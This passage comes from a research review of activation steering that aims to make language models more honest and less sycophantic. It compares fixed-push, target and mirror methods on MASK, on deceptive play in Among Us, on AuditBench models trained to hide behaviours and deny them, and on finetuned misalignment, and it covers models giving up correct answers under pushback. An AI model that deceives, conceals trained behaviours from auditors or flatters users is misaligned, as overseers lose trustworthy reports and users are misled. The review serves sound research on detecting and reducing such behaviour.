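To find the direction, they averaged the activations over each training reply and trained a logistic regression probe to tell honest replies from dishonest ones. The steering direction is the probe's weight vector, rescaled to length one. An activation's score along this direction, ρ, is its position on a line from dishonest to honest, and the boundary m is the point where the probe rates both labels equally likely. In the truthfulness experiments, Li and colleagues got better results from the difference in means than from probe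 weights. The choice matters less here for Llama, because the two directions are nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94. In Qwen the similarity is lower, at 0.80.

### A fixed push, a target and a mirror

Let μ⁺ and μ⁻ be the average positions of honest and dishonest replies, and σ⁺ the standard deviation of the honest ones. The three methods move a token from ρ to ρ':

- **Fixed push:** ρ' = ρ + α(μ⁺ − μ⁻), for every token
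- **Target:** ρ' = μ⁺ + ασ⁺, only if ρ < m
- **Mirror:** ρ' = ρ + 2α(m − ρ), only if ρ < m

Suppose the averages are 3 and −3 and the boundary is 0. Let α be 1 for the fixed push and the mirror, and 0 for the target method, which puts the target at 3. A token at −2 moves to 4 under the fixed push, to 3 under the target method and to 2 under the mirror, which reflects it across the boundary. A token at 1 is already on the honest side, so the target method and the mirror leave it alone, but the fixed push moves it to 7, well past the typical honest reply.

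The Llama honesty experiments used much larger coefficients: 4 for the fixed push and the mirror, and 36 for the target method. If σ⁺ were 0.5 in the toy example, the token at −2 would move to 22 with the fixed push, 14 with the mirror and 21 with the target method. A token at −0.1, barely on the dishonest side, would move only to 0.7 with the mirror but to 21 with the target method. This difference matters for ordinary text.

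### How much honesty came back

The table gives the judge's scores for each method at its chosen setting. It also covers a second trait, compassion, for which the malicious prompt told the model to be dismissive.

| Model and trait | Aligned prompt | Malicious prompt | Fixed push | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 93 | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Qwen, honesty | 94 | 31 | 80 | 66 | 54 |
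| Llama, compassion | 81 | 25 | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen, compassion | 83 | 20 | 71 | 77 | 78 |

On Llama, the target method closed 77% of the honesty gap between the two prompts and the mirror closed 55%. Coherence fell from 94 to between 87 and 89. The researchers seem to have chosen the layers and coefficients using the same scenarios they tested on, so the scores are probably slightly inflated. None of the methods matched the honest system prompt, which a developer who controls the prompt could use instead.

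These scores come from steering every token, including those of the malicious prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the reply tokens, honesty on Llama reached just 38 to 42. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the reply begins. If so, much of the effect is closer to weakening that instruction than to making the model more honest.

For compassion, they built the direction from 50 emotionally difficult user messages, each with compassionate and dismissive replies, and tested it on 40 more. The steered Llama came within ten points of the aligned prompt under all three methods, and still scored 62 when they steered only the reply. The compassionate and dismissive activations overlapped less than the honest and dishonest ones. The task may also be easier, since any reply can have a warm tone, while an honest reply has to disclose particular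 facts.

### The cost to ordinary answers

Honesty steering made Llama worse at other tasks. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.9% with the mirror, to 65.8% with the target method, and by about 13 points with the fixed push. On AlpacaEval, a judge compared the steered and unsteered models' answers to ordinary instructions, so a 50% win rate for the steered model would mean no loss. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, the team's summary of the work, gives win rates of about 42% for the mirror and 9% for each of the other two methods.

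The target method did so badly because Llama's activations on ordinary text fall near or below the honesty boundary. The method treats many harmless tokens as dishonest and moves them a long way, like the token at −0.1 in the example. The mirror barely moves tokens close to the boundary. On Qwen, honesty steering with the target method lowered MMLU accuracy by only about 0.6 points. On Llama, compassion steering lowered it by about four points with the target method, about seven with the fixed push and almost nothing with the mirror. So steering only the tokens below a threshold protects a model's abilities only if ordinary text falls above the threshold, which a developer has to check for each model and trait.

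The methods also differed over longer conversations. In 20 five-turn conversations, a simulated user pressed the steered model on the concealed parts of a failure, one at a time. All three methods kept honesty close to the honest prompt's level, but the fixed push caused the most repetition, while the mirror caused little more than the honest prompt did. Over ten turns of compassion steering on Llama, the fixed push also made the model's replies less coherent, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within them rose from about 4% to 18%.

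### Lying under pressure

The MASK benchmark tests whether a model is honest about facts it already knows. Each of its 1,500 examples has a pressure prompt, such as a request for a press statement, that gives the model a reason to state something false. Ren and colleagues also ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the model answers inconsistently, they record no belief and do not count a lie. Otherwise, a judge extracts the claim from each reply and a program compares the claims. The labels matched hand labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150.

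Herbster and colleagues used the direction they had built from workplace failures to raise Llama's MASK honesty score from 53.6% to 77.1% with the fixed push, 81.2% with the target method and 75.5% with the mirror. Qwen's score rose from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%. Llama's gains were largest when the model was under pressure to misstate known facts or facts given in the prompt, and smaller for made-up statistics.

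This is better evidence of honesty than the original test, because the researchers did not write the truth and an order to conceal it into every prompt. But Ren and colleagues do not count evasion as a lie or measure lies of omission, so a model can improve its score by dodging the question more often. The hidden-failure scenarios do penalise dodging, so the two tests partly make up for each other's gaps.

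### Games, hidden behaviours and bad finetuning

Three more tests used the same direction on deception that a malicious prompt had not caused. One used *Among Us*, a game in which impostors try to avoid detection by the other players, called crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a text version for language models. According to their post on *Among Us*, its prompts give the rules and objectives without ordering anyone to lie. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the two impostors, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method.

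They attribute the change to honesty, saying that neither method causes measurable capability loss. That does not fit their own result that the target method lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points. Some impostors may have lost because they played badly, so the 80% figure is more convincing. Counting how often steered impostors gave themselves away would help distinguish honesty from bad play.

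The models with hidden behaviours come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and was further trained not to confess it. A language model acting as an investigator questions each version and makes ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right.

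An earlier honesty vector from Sheshadri and colleagues lowered the investigator's success rate to 22.3%, from 35.5% with conversation alone. The steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads. With the vector from Herbster and colleagues, the investigator found 83% to 91% of hidden behaviours in two groups of models, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. Herbster and colleagues used different data, a different layer and a different method, so it is hard to say which change helped most.

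Those two groups had learned their behaviours from documents describing them, which makes them the easier models to audit. One tool has the model continue plain text from openings that a second model writes. It needs no access to activations and had already reached 86.6% and 82.6% on these groups. Steering did about as well, but it is an open question whether it would do as well on models trained from example conversations, where the text tool helped much less. The score also doesn't penalise false confessions as long as one of the ten guesses is right.

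The last test concerned emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Finetuning Llama on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the finetuned model with the original model's vector raised the MASK score to 79.4% under the target method and 74.6% under the mirror. The rate of misaligned answers fell by about half or less, to 24.2% and 20.8% respectively.

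### What a malicious prompt can stand in for

Telling a model to lie is an easy way to produce examples of lying, but people worry most about deception that nobody asked for. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B, using some prompts that told the model to deceive and others that only gave it an incentive. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, whereas unrelated directions would have a similarity of about 0.01.

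Vectors derived from instructed lies also reduced spontaneous lying. Subtracting one lowered the judge's score for spontaneous omission from 49.7 to 17.4 out of 100, close to the 14.0 reached with a vector derived from spontaneous omissions. Spontaneous fabrication occurred in only a few scenarios, and subtracting the instructed vector removed it in 97% of cases there. Random vectors of the same strength removed it in 35%, so some of these lies were easy to disrupt even without a vector derived from lying.

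Instructed lies were less useful for detection. A classifier trained to separate fabrications, omissions and honest answers labelled every instructed fabrication correctly, but only 16% of the spontaneous ones. Luikham's best steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt, where classifiers trained on spontaneous lies did barely better than chance. Truthfulness showed the same difference between the best place to detect a property and the best place to steer it.

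A malicious prompt therefore seems a reasonable substitute for an incentive to lie when building a vector, at least in this one model. It is less useful for testing whether the model will disclose something it has concealed on its own. In the hidden-failure scenarios, the prompt describes a mistake that never happened, so a steered model might score well by becoming more likely to repeat what its prompt contains. Such a model would also be worse at keeping legitimate secrets.

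Training a model to lie doesn't fully solve the problem either. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that many such models cannot be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. Lies learned from one source also don't always resemble those from another. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on models' own lies, but these detectors barely beat prompted models on unfamiliar cases. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* gives about a 60% chance that its vectors survive realistic finetuning and about a 50% chance that the direction covers untested forms of misalignment.

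### Other ways to steer for honesty

Herbster and colleagues steer at a single layer. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, spread the push over many layers, strongest at a chosen layer c and fading on either side. The strength at layer k is

α_k = exp(−(k − c)² / 2s²)

where s sets how widely the push spreads. They tested this bell-shaped schedule on MASK with seven smaller models, and it beat both no steering and single-layer steering in six of them. On Llama 3.1 8B, honesty rose from 20.8% to 38.0%. Single-layer steering lowered honesty on Qwen2.5 7B from 27.0% to 24.4%, while the schedule raised it to 33.9%. Mistral 7B was the exception, with 40.7% for a single layer and 32.9% for the schedule.

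In two of the models, the schedule also beat random, uniform and block-shaped ways of spreading the same total strength, so how the strength is spread matters as well as how much there is. But Góral and colleagues tuned their settings on a quarter of MASK and reported scores on the whole benchmark, including that quarter. Their models and judge also differ from those of Herbster and colleagues, so we can't tell from the percentages which approach is better.

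Steering for honesty has also failed. *Rift* (2026) describes a direction that separated lies from honest answers well in several models. Subtracting it from the activations of Qwen2.5 1.5B while the model was lying restored the truth in none of eight cases. Adding it to an honest model seemed to produce lies every time, because the correct word had disappeared from the answers, but the answers were actually incoherent. Eight cases in one very small model are weak evidence, but they show why a test of honesty steering has to check what the model says in place of the lie.

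A steered answer can be useful even if no user sees it. *Steering Vectors Can Help LLM Judges Detect Subtle Dishonesty* uses a vector built from a single example to produce a more honest alternative to a model's reply. The alternative helped model judges notice subtle manipulation in the original.

A plain instruction to be honest remains competitive with steering. Ren and colleagues put a short request to be honest and truthful ahead of each system prompt, which raised MASK honesty by 12.2 points on Llama 2 7B and 8.8 on Llama 2 13B. They also trained small additions to the models' weights that pushed activations toward honesty, which gained less on the 7B model (6.6 points) but more on the 13B model (13.1 points). Neither approach came close to eliminating lies.

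## Sycophancy and agreement with the user's opinion

A model can be sycophantic without hiding anything, for example by agreeing with one user that cats make better pets than dogs and with the next that dogs are better. Panickssery and colleagues tried to increase and decrease sycophancy in Llama 2 Chat, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, along with six other behaviours such as refusal and willingness to be corrected. Sycophancy was among the hardest to change. Later experiments suggest that a steering vector like theirs may affect agreement in general, including justified agreement.

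### A vector from answer letters

The sycophancy questions came from an earlier collection written by language models. In each one, a user describes their background and opinions, then asks a question with two lettered options, one of which matches those opinions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI researcher called Mark rejects the view that work on interpreting models is on the wrong track, then asks whether the model agrees or disagrees with that view, so the sycophantic answer is "(B) Disagree".

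Panickssery and colleagues applied contrastive activation addition to 1,000 of these questions. For each question, they took the difference in activations between the letter of the sycophantic answer and the other letter, then averaged these differences. The difference between the letters A and B cancels out of the average only if each is the sycophantic answer about equally often.

A single letter can capture a trait because it commits the model to a position. When the researchers fixed the letter and let the model keep writing, its text supported that answer. One question came from a Sikh user named Harjit. After the sycophantic letter, Llama 2 wrote "As a Sikh, I completely agree", adopting both the user's religion and opinion. After the other letter, it wrote that many other paths can lead to spiritual fulfilment.

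To choose a layer, the researchers steered at each one with coefficients of −1 and +1 and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. The effect was largest around layer 13 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. A vector taken from layer 13 also worked at other layers, and worked better at some earlier ones. The effect dropped steeply at about layer 17, perhaps because the model has already used the relevant information by then. The researchers rescaled the vectors for all seven behaviours to the same length and added them only at tokens after the user's prompt.

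### What changed in Llama 2

On the 13B model, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56, but adding the vector also lowered it, to 0.60. The 7B model showed the same pattern, with 0.69 unsteered, 0.54 after subtraction and 0.62 after addition. The 13B model's scores after subtraction (−1) and addition (+1) differed by only 0.04 for sycophancy, compared with 0.19 to 0.38 for the other six behaviours, including hallucination. With 50 questions, the drop from 0.63 to 0.60 could be noise, though a drop in both models makes that less likely.

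The vector worked better on written answers. Panickssery and colleagues wrote a set of open questions and had GPT-4 score the 7B model's replies for sycophancy from 0 to 10. The average was 0.26 with the vector subtracted, 0.58 without steering and 1.26 with the vector added. The scores moved in the intended directions, and the relative changes are large, but all three scores are near the bottom of the scale. The unsteered model was hardly sycophantic on these questions, so there was little sycophancy for steering to remove.

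The published examples use coefficients of 2 and −2. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the positively steered model called it a great idea and the negatively steered one declined to recommend it. The contrast was weaker for a user who believed in healing crystals. The positively steered model described what many people believe about crystals without saying it shared the belief, while the negatively steered one said that no scientific evidence supports healing crystals.

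Yang, Zehr and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why adding the vector would make written answers more sycophantic and letter choices less so. They built sycophancy vectors for three newer open models from questions similar to those in the Llama 2 study, and these pointed almost the same way as vectors built from the study's own questions (cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.96). In SmolLM3 3B, the probability of the sycophantic answer fell from 0.83 without steering to 0.57 at the strongest negative setting and 0.65 at the strongest positive one.

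This happened because steering pushed the model toward the word "Agree". In a third of the test questions, the user rejected a claim, as Mark did, so the sycophantic answer was "Disagree". Strong positive steering made the model answer "Agree" anyway. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, steering pushed the model toward B instead of A, so the model was following the word rather than the letter.

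This doesn't fully explain the Llama 2 result. In SmolLM3, the push toward "Agree" came almost entirely from steering the question's tokens. Steering only the model's own turn, as Panickssery and colleagues did, nearly removed this push and left a small effect in the expected direction. The Llama 2 vector may therefore have had little effect on the letters because the model had already read the question before the steering began. It remains unclear why adding the vector lowered the score.

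Yang, Zehr and colleagues also had a judge score written replies to 20 prompts for sycophancy on a scale of 0 to 100. Adding the vector raised the score from 23.0 to 49.5 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3 8B, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 in OLMo 3 7B. Subtracting it lowered all three models' scores to between 16 and 17. Coherence hardly changed. However, every prompt asked the model to endorse something dubious, such as proposing at a friend's wedding during the vows. Agreeing was always the sycophantic reply, so the test could not distinguish flattery from a general readiness to agree.

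### System prompts, finetuning and general knowledge

Panickssery and colleagues compared steering with two system prompts on the 13B model. The first was "You are an agreeable assistant that makes others feel good." The second was "You think for yourself and are always truthful." The table gives the average probability of the sycophantic answer.

| System prompt | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
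|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Agreeable | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Truthful | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Subtracting the vector reduced sycophancy more than the truthful prompt did, and combining the two reduced it the most. The agreeable prompt alone increased sycophancy the most, and adding the vector undid its effect. The researchers tried several prompts but acknowledge that better ones may exist.

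They also finetuned two copies of the 7B model on the questions used to build the vector, one to choose the sycophantic letters and the other to choose the opposite ones. On held-out questions, the copy trained to be sycophantic reached 44% accuracy, worse than guessing, while the copy trained against sycophancy reached 90%. On open questions, the copy trained to be sycophantic scored 0.00, and the copy trained against sycophancy scored 0.58, the same as the original model.

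Panickssery and colleagues concluded that finetuning on multiple-choice questions had failed to generalise to written answers, while steering succeeded. This conclusion is reasonable for the second copy, but the first had not learned the multiple-choice task, so it had nothing to generalise. The researchers also did not tune the training settings. Adding the vector to the copy trained against sycophancy produced a score of 1.58, the highest in the comparison, so the training had evidently not removed whatever the vector acts on.

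Subtracting the vector also lowered the 13B model's average probability for the correct answer on a two-option version of MMLU, from 0.63 to 0.58. Adding the vector gave 0.64. Guessing would score 0.50 on this version, so the model lost five of its 13 percentage points above chance, though the paper describes the effects of steering on MMLU as not significant. Five of the other six vectors also lowered the score when subtracted, to between 0.57 and 0.61, so the loss probably has little to do with sycophancy in particular.

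Subtracting the vector raised the 13B model's TruthfulQA score slightly, from 0.60 to 0.62, and adding it lowered the score to 0.57. Subtraction may have stopped the model from deferring to what it expected users to believe. It may also have made the model more willing to contradict people, which would raise the score too because many of the benchmark's true answers begin with a negation.

### Testing both sides of a question

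When a user says that the Earth is round, the model should agree. A vector that reduces only sycophancy would preserve this agreement, but the method for building the Llama 2 vector has no step that ensures it. All the positive examples side with the user and all the negative ones don't, and no example is labeled by whether the user is right.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by presenting both sides of 25 topics. For example, the user says that the Earth is flat in one conversation and that it is round in another. The topics included matters of taste (such as tea or coffee), debatable opinions, common misconceptions and six settled facts. Buchan prompted the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation and share its genuine opinion, then stated the user's view and asked for a yes or no with an explanation. Buchan collected 20 replies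 to each of the 50 statements.

On seven topics, the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time, which Buchan counted as sycophantic. It agreed with every user who preferred cats to dogs and with 95% of those who preferred dogs.

To build the steering vector, Buchan sorted the replies on a training set of topics by whether the model had agreed. The vector was the average activation before a disagreeing reply minus the average before an agreeing one, taken at layer 8 on the last token before the reply. Adding it should make the model disagree more often. There were three possible outcomes:

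- If the vector affected only deference, agreement would fall on the sycophantic topics and hold steady on the facts.
- If it simply made the model say no, agreement would fall equally on both.
- If it affected agreement in general but some kinds of agreement resisted it, both would fall by different amounts.

The third outcome occurred, with agreement falling far more on sycophantic items than on correct statements. At a coefficient of 2, it fell by 88.9 percentage points on the sycophantic items, from a baseline of 93.2%, and by 14.3 points on correct statements, from a baseline of 95.7%. The baselines were close, so they don't explain the 74.6-point gap between the two drops. Random directions, tested on some of the items, produced a gap of only 7.3 points.

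Steering probably reduced agreement with correct factual statements by somewhat more than 14.3%. The 95.7% baseline matches Buchan's topic-by-topic rates only if one of the six factual topics is left out. That topic is whether humans and dinosaurs lived at the same time, and the model agreed just 55% of the time that they did not. With all six topics included, agreement with correct statements fell by 20%. The steered model was less willing to affirm that the Earth is round, that the moon landing was real and that vaccines do not cause autism.

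Researchers usually test sycophancy by giving the model opinions or false claims and counting how often it agrees. Such a test would miss a loss of agreement with users who are right. Before steering, Llama agreed with false statements, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6% of the time, so steering could hardly lower that rate. A vector that suppresses all agreement would leave these scores almost unchanged and seem to target only sycophancy.

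One-sided tests can also find sycophancy where there is none. Llama agreed with 90% of users who said books are better than movies but only 16% of those who preferred movies, so it seems to have consistently preferred books.

The same caution applies to more uniformly positive results. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that steering reduced sycophancy in all 30 configurations tested, with the three best models ending at about 25%. A lower rate of sycophancy does not show whether steering also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

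Buchan also predicted which topics steering would affect most, using the lower of a topic's two agreement rates, which is high only if the model agrees with both sides. This lower rate correlated with the size of the steering effect at 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because an agreement rate that starts at zero cannot fall. The ethics of zoos did not fit the pattern. The model usually agreed both that zoos are unethical and that they are ethical, but steering reduced its agreement by 24% instead of the predicted 72%.

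### The effect of the prompt

The prompt's wording affected how much correct agreement the model lost. Buchan applied the same vector, at half the earlier strength, under three prompts. The neutral prompt asked only whether the model agreed with the statement, and the expert prompt told the model it was an expert giving an honest assessment.

| Prompt | Agreement on sycophantic items, before and after steering | Agreement with correct statements, before and after steering |
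|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93.3% → 41.1% | 100% → 96.6% |
| Neutral | 5.0% → 0% | 100% → 70.0% |
| Expert | 1.7% → 1.7% | 100% → 93.3% |

Steering did the most damage under the neutral prompt, where there was almost no sycophancy to remove. Buchan suggests that the friendly setting both causes the sycophancy and partly protects agreement about facts. A simpler explanation is that the vector came from casual conversations and works less well with other prompts. Each figure for correct statements also rests on only about 30 replies about three facts, so 70% means that roughly nine replies changed.

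The table also shows that this sycophancy came mostly from the request to play a friend with opinions. Without that request, the model declined to take a side on cats and dogs. Changing the prompt removed nearly all the sycophancy without reducing correct agreement, and no setting of the vector did both.

### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, got a more encouraging result by separating the kinds of agreement before building any vectors. In their terms, a model that answers 5 to a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 shows sycophantic agreement, while one that answers 6 to a user who believes the answer is 6 shows genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise is a separate label for replies that flatter the user, whether or not the answer is right.

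A model that can't answer a question correctly might give the same wrong answer as the user without deferring to them. The researchers therefore kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly. With a neutral prompt, the correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next most probable answer, and the model had to give it in at least 80% of 50 samples. The questions covered arithmetic and simple facts, such as which country a city is in. For each question, the researchers independently varied whether the user was right and whether the reply contained praise.

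The direction for each of the three behaviours is a difference in mean activations, read at the end of the reply. In Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, where the directions were nearly at right angles, and rose somewhat after layer 30. Early layers seem to encode that the reply agrees with the user, and only later layers encode whether the user was right. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

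Steering was also selective. The table shows how far each vector moved its own behaviour, in percentage points averaged over layers, and the larger of its effects on the other two behaviours.

| Model and vector | Target behaviour | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 30B, praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
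| Llama 3.1 8B, genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Selectivity depended heavily on the layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues called a layer selective if steering there changed the target behaviour by at least three points and by at least three times the side effect. Between 11% and 63% of layers qualified, depending on the model and behaviour. Steering remained selective when they first removed the other two behaviours' directions from the activations, which suggests that each vector's effect did not depend on a component shared with the others.

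Steering in these tests mostly made the models more sycophantic. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered model answered almost everything correctly, so steering could only raise sycophantic agreement, which started near zero, and lower genuine agreement, which started at its maximum. Reducing sycophancy in a model that already has it is harder and more useful.

Vennemeyer and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA questions in which the user suggests an answer, without the knowledge filter. Qwen3 30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of replies and correctly agreed with a true claim in 6.2%. Subtracting the vector for sycophantic agreement lowered these rates to 45.3% and 6.0%. They report a selectivity of 4.5, but that number compares percentage points, and genuine agreement could not fall by many points from 6.2%. In relative terms, sycophantic agreement fell by 9% and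 genuine agreement by 3%, so the vector was still selective, but the reduction was modest.

The praise result also rests on a narrow test, in which the model completed a sentence beginning "you are" with an adjective and a classifier rated the completion. A vector that makes the model finish this sentence with "brilliant" may not increase flattery in its ordinary replies.

Flattery is common in ordinary replies. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, count praise as excessive when it exceeds what the quality of the user's contribution and the user's expected ability justify. By this measure, GPT-5.4 overpraised in 15.1% of replies overall and in 53.9% of replies on moral reasoning. Their method separated excessive from deserved praise much better than GPT-5.4 did as an ordinary judge (0.919 against 0.700, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A steering study that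 scores sycophancy with a general-purpose judge could therefore miss a change in flattery, even if it measures agreement well.

### Why the two results differ

Buchan sorted examples by whether the model agreed, and Vennemeyer and colleagues also sorted them by whether the user was right. A toy model with two numbers per activation shows how much this matters. Let the first number record agreement and the second record that the model is going along with something false:

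- sycophantic agreement: (1, 1)
- genuine agreement: (1, 0)
- disagreement: (0, 0)

Pooling equal numbers of both kinds of agreement gives an average of (1, 0.5). Subtracting the average for disagreement gives a vector of (1, 0.5), which acts mainly on agreement. If the vector is instead the average for sycophantic agreement alone minus the average of the other two groups, (0.5, 0), it is (0.5, 1), which acts mainly on going along with falsehoods. This vector still has some effect on agreement, so sorting by correctness reduces the problem without removing it.

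If the second number were always zero, as it might be in an early layer, the vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement would both be (0.5, 0). This matches the near-perfect overlap that Vennemeyer and colleagues found in early layers. Buchan steered at layer 8 because the effect was largest there, while Vennemeyer and colleagues' steering began to work at about layer 20. Moving to a later layer would not have fixed the pooled vector, which also reduced correct agreement at layer 16 and did almost nothing at layer 24.

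Buchan found that activations before sycophantic and factual agreement varied along different directions, even at layer 8. The similarity between the two sets of directions was 0.153 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.317 for random splits of the same data. This seems to conflict with another of Buchan's findings, that the steering vector overlapped about equally with both sets. Buchan concludes that the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently, but that steering with this simple vector cannot exploit the difference.

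The separation at layer 8 may come from a difference in topic. The sycophantic items were mostly about pets, drinks and seasons, while the factual ones were about science and history. Comparing them with random splits does not rule this out. Vennemeyer and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same arithmetic question with users who were right and users who were wrong.

Topic may have influenced Buchan's vector too. The model agreed with nearly everything on the sycophantic topics, so those replies would have been almost entirely in the agreeing group. The vector could therefore push the model away from casual questions of taste as well as from agreement, which might partly explain why sycophantic items were so much easier to change. Computing a vector from equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing replies on each topic would test this.

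The two results are compatible, because a vector that contrasts all agreement with all disagreement can damage deserved agreement, while one that accounts for whether the user was right can be more selective. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a difference in means over mixed examples overlaps with every behaviour in the mixture, so it moves several of them at once. This helps explain why the cruder vectors in the Llama 2 study still had some effect. The missing experiment is to subtract a vector built from examples sorted by correctness from a sycophantic model, then present the model with both sides of each topic.

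Even a successful result there might not carry over to opinions, because a question such as whether cats are better than dogs has no correct answer. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, built one vector from replies that accepted a user's false claim and another from replies that gave up a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. In Gemma 3 12B, the two had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other's examples as on its own. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity was −0.11. Steering with the matching vector changed Llama's sycophancy rate by up to 22 points on facts and 59 points on opinions. With the vectors exchanged, the rate changed by at most 11 points on facts and 19 on opinions.

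Baez and colleagues then reduced Llama's sycophancy with either one vector from the combined examples or two separate vectors, each with its own coefficient. They rejected settings that produced too many replies that were neither clearly sycophantic nor clearly not. Sycophancy fell to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions with the combined vector, and to 9% and 7% with the separate vectors. Using separate vectors helped more on opinions, where a vector learned from arithmetic would probably help least.

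Buchan suggests steering individual attention heads. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found this more effective than steering the residual stream when a user challenges a correct answer. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reuses vectors for sceptical roles that were not designed to address sycophancy. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no direction for giving in to repeated challenges that worked in either model, so this behaviour may need a separate treatment.

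## Giving up a correct answer under pushback

Sycophancy can also appear after a model has answered. The model answers a factual question correctly, the user objects without giving a reason, and the model switches to a wrong answer. Aamir and Bin Adil measured this in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, a September 2026 study of two very small chat models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. As a first step towards steering against this behavior, they also looked for a direction in the residual stream that predicts when a model will give in, but found none strong enough to use.

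### Four kinds of pressure

Qwen answered 159 TriviaQA questions correctly and Llama answered 164. The researchers then challenged each correct answer in four separate conversations. In one, the user simply expressed doubt ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). In the others, the user claimed to be an expert, said the answer was upsetting, or said that everyone else disagreed.

A model judge identified the final answer in each second reply, and a switch to a wrong answer counted as a flip. Searching the text for the correct answer instead underestimated the flip rate by about 18 percentage points in Qwen and 24 in Llama, because a reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains the correct answer, Mars.

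| Pressure | Qwen2.5-1.5B flips | Llama-3.2-1B flips |
|---|---|---|
| Plain doubt | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| Everyone else disagrees | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| Claimed expertise | 37.7% | 37.2% |
| Distress | 37.7% | 52.4% |
| All | 41.8% | 43.1% |

The overall rates were almost the same, but Qwen gave up correct answers most often under plain doubt, and Llama did so most often under distress. Qwen gave up its correct answer on 32 questions under doubt but not distress, and on 13 under distress but not doubt. For Llama, the counts were 8 and 32. Llama also dropped its answer without offering another in 8.2% of conversations, compared with 1.4% for Qwen.

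The original results used only one wording for each kind of pressure. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, tested eight Qwen and Llama models with five wordings of each challenge. The contrast between doubt and distress held up in the Qwen models and in Llama 3.1 8B, where it ran in the opposite direction. It did not hold up in Llama-3.2-1B, so the original result for that model depended on the particular wording.

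### A direction that fits its own data

The September study used questions on which the model had flipped under some kinds of pressure and held firm under others. For each conversation, the researchers recorded the activation at every layer at the last token before the second reply. For each question, they subtracted the average activation before holding firm from the average before flipping, then averaged these differences across questions to get the direction. Comparing conversations about the same question keeps the direction from merely separating hard questions from easy ones.

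They evaluated the direction by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flip lies further along it than a randomly chosen hold. If two flips lie at 5 and 3 and two holds at 4 and 1, the flip is further along in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A pilot on Qwen, with 52 conversations about 13 questions, gave an AUROC of 0.81. But it scored the direction on the same conversations that had produced it. Each activation had 1,536 numbers, about 30 for every conversation, and with so many numbers a difference in means can separate almost any labelling of a few examples. A toy case with four numbers shows why:

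- flips: (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0)
- holds: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1)

The difference in means is (½, ½, −½, −½). Both flips score ½ and both holds score −½, which gives a perfect AUROC of 1. Any other division of these examples into two pairs would also give 1, so this result reflects overfitting and is not evidence that the direction detects flipping. If we leave out the first flip, the direction becomes (0, 1, −½, −½) and the first flip scores 0. Every other example also scores 0 when left out, so the AUROC falls to 0.5.

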